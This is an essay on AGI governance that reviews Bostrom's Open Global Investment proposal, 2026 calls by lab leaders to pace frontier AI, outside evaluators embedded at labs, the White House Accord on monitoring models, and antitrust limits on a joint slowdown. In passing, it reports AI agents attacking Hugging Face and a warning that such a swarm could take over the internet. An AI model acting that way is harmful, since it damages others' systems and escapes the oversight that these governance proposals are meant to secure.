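*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to private companies and letting people, charities and governments worldwide buy shares in them. The host government, probably that of the United States, would still set safety rules and could stop a company from training or selling a dangerous model. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares.

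The model, OGI for short, has two versions. In OGI-1, the government helps one company get far ahead, for example by restricting its rivals' access to chips and letting it buy those rivals despite antitrust law. In OGI-N, the government doesn't favour any one of several companies, so the industry looks much like today's but with wider ownership. Bostrom doesn't favour either version. If AGI is much like other technologies, he reasons, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If the main danger is misaligned superintelligence, the leader needs to be able to pause, which is harder when rivals are close behind.

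He is clearer about nationalisation, which he opposes partly because an American government project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96 worldwide, while stock ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure OGI is slightly less unequal, but both are extremely unequal.

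Owning shares is also different from having control. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, carrying, for example, 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If the founders had 0.1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else had one-vote shares, the founders would have just over half the votes. He would like votes, as well as shares, to be widely spread, but founders have little reason to agree.

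Bostrom's other arguments are stronger. Courts and investors already understand property rights, whereas a new AGI agency would be untested. A private company and a government could each restrain the other, and rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Foreign investors would have less reason to sabotage a project they partly owned. Bostrom concedes that China might still build its own AGI, because the United States could refuse to sell it the best systems. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 suggests that a government can badly hurt a company without taking any of its property.

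A race among several labs might be less intense if the same investors owned shares in all of them. Those investors would lose little when one lab beat another, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model would work like lower enmity, meaning that each team minds less if another wins. But executives run the labs, and their pay and reputations depend on their own lab winning.

### The call to slow down

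More than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs signed an open letter in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The signers asked the government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*. They wanted the ability to slow down later, and OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support. Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

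In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower progress now. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he thought an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean that labs should take enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting training.

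He proposed three steps, which labs and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

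Altman agreed that labs should pace the frontier and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Hassabis also expressed support. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities wouldn't address Amodei's first worry, since a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one. It might even make an agreement harder to keep, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a safe pace often breaks down when firms can hide their newest models for longer.

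Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for using most computing power to serve people instead of racing towards self-improvement. Joel Thayer, writing in Townhall, says Meta has pledged to do this and wants every lab to devote at least 75% of its compute to customers. He cites an estimate that they now devote less than 40%. The share of compute used for research is easier to measure than the pace of development, but capping it is a weak limit while total compute keeps growing. If a lab cut its research share from 60% to 25% and its compute grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's had been doing, its research compute would return to its old level in under eight months.

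Amodei's critics questioned whose interests his proposal would serve. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that slowed every lab equally would preserve the current ranking, which suits whoever is ahead. President Trump rejected a slowdown. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. That suspicion has some basis, since Amodei does want to keep restricting China's access to chips.

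The AI researcher Jeremy Howard had suggested something less convenient for the leader in June, in a post that Willison (2026) quotes. The lab with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier research, but other labs could. Howard doesn't want to slow AI down, but thought labs should do this if they meant what they said. The frontier would stop advancing only until a follower overtook the leader, though Howard claimed it would stop by definition. Until then, the leader would be waiting for its rivals, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing. His proposal is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause, since the leader would help the followers.

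By the end of November Amodei wanted legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other labs near the frontier verifiably did the same. The two positions are compatible if he is rejecting only an indefinite halt. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Other labs would also need to know this before negotiating with Anthropic.

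### Evaluators inside the labs

The best evidence that anyone has kept a pledge concerns Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had offices, company computers and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, but it can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents. METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what was removed.

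METR's access doesn't extend to customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Other evaluators have much less access. SecureBio, which works on biosecurity, was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The labs also choose their own evaluators.

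Mowshowitz praises the commitment but thinks it has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because giving evaluators the same access as employees would expose intellectual property. Limited access most hurts evaluators' ability to judge how fast a lab is moving. If they can't see how a model is designed, they may miss an algorithmic advance that lets the lab move faster without more chips.

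There is less evidence for other companies. OpenAI was still negotiating access with reviewers in October. Even at Anthropic, the evaluators' presence shows only that the company kept a promise to be watched, not that it slowed down. OpenAI paused model training after the July attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reports, and again in September. Both times it was responding to its own incidents, not keeping an agreement with its competitors.

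### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI develop frontier models, and Nvidia makes chips. Under the one-page document, each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator should check it independently, and a board committee should oversee all three.

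Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended without signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test a model. A yearly visit from an auditor would satisfy the text, a much weaker requirement than Amodei's first step. The Accord's four parts also don't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

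The Accord could still be useful. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and said it might make sense to turn the measures into law. But in December, officials and companies were still setting dates for the auditors to start, so it is too early to say whether the signatories have kept their word.

### Preparing to pace

Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, make a more cautious case in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure that slowing down would do more good than harm. They find real evidence that labs are getting close to automating AI research, but think it unclear how much this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. They argue that a government that hasn't prepared will be unable to pace AI well if that turns out to be necessary, and might give in to public anger and do something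 crude, such as banning new data centres.

In their version of pacing, the government first specifies the point at which automated research would pose severe risks. A lab that passes that point then gets incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

Most of the preparation for a coordinated slowdown is useful even if no lab slows down. It includes better tools for verifying agreements between parties who distrust each other, and more public information about how labs automate their work. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers explain how they assess risk before using a model internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

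Fist and colleagues also say that no measure should put careful labs or countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulatory system that someone could misuse by "concentrating power in a small set of companies". Their worry is well founded, because a few large labs could afford to comply with rules that a new company couldn't, and then use safety meetings to settle other matters. A pacing agreement could turn into a cartel, which would have some of a single project's market power without being one organisation that a government could supervise.

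### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Antitrust law exists to prevent cartels. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that agreements to limit output are a classic example. A joint pause looks like such an agreement, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

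The labs' legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. In Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, labs test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other labs stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, the labs have no agreement and run little legal risk, but they have little reason to expect rivals to follow. If the labs sign a contract with each other, the risk is high. They could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. Felstead thinks this arrangement is easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. Commitments, notifications and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they make it easier to prove that the labs had an agreement.

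A safety motive may not protect labs that coordinate from antitrust liability. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good. A judge might be more sympathetic to labs trying to prevent a catastrophe, but the labs' lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

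The same reasoning creates a problem for OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. One company's public promise isn't an agreement, but to carry it out, OpenAI would have to agree with the rival on what it would stop doing and what help it would give. A court could see that as an agreement between competitors that one will leave the market. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which quotes the promise, reports concern inside the labs that working together could attract regulators' attention.

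An act of Congress requiring every lab to slow down would largely solve the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. The same is probably true of an act requiring labs to let a designated leader go ahead. A promise from the federal government not to enforce antitrust law, as Bostrom suggests for OGI-1, would protect companies less, because state attorneys general and customers could still sue.

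### Asking for an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for weeks and didn't need one. They may both be right, because talking about safety is much less risky than agreeing on a pace. But the companies seem to have wanted more than permission to talk. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had also tried to add an AI exemption to a defence bill.

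Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination would protect large companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

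Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any lab with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or when to release a model, which are the ones that matter for a slowdown. A lab could ask the department to review a specific plan in advance.

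Coordination already carries legal risk. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation may be wrong, since public statements of support for an essay aren't obviously an agreement. But it gives every lab a reason to be careful about what it says next. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

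### Compared with a single project

A single project is easier to stop because it has one decision-maker. Several labs would have to agree on whether the evidence of danger was serious enough to stop, and then agree on when to resume. Anthropic has acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Neither Amodei's three steps nor the Accord specifies who would settle disputes.

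Several labs also have several sets of weights to protect, and embedding evaluators gives a few more people access to each lab. Coordination doesn't remove the extra chances of a misaligned AI that come with having more labs. If a single project had a 5% chance of producing one, three independent labs would be equally safe only if coordination cut each lab's chance to about 1.7%. For six labs, the figure is about 0.9%. The labs wouldn't need to cut it so far if well-behaved AI could protect people from misaligned AI.

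On the other hand, coordination among several labs doesn't require anyone to work out which lab is closest to AGI or most responsible, and misjudging one company doesn't put it in charge of everything. Rivals and outside evaluators can still expose a lab that hides an accident or serves a small group of insiders. If a government seizes one lab, the others still exist.

Coordination also does less damage if it fails early. Each lab would still have its staff, chips and models, whereas a collapsed national project might leave behind companies that had lost all three. The labs might trust each other less afterwards, especially if one had cheated. Researchers who found the agreed pace too slow could also leave and start a competing lab outside the agreement. A law that applied to every developer would prevent this within the United States, but not in China.
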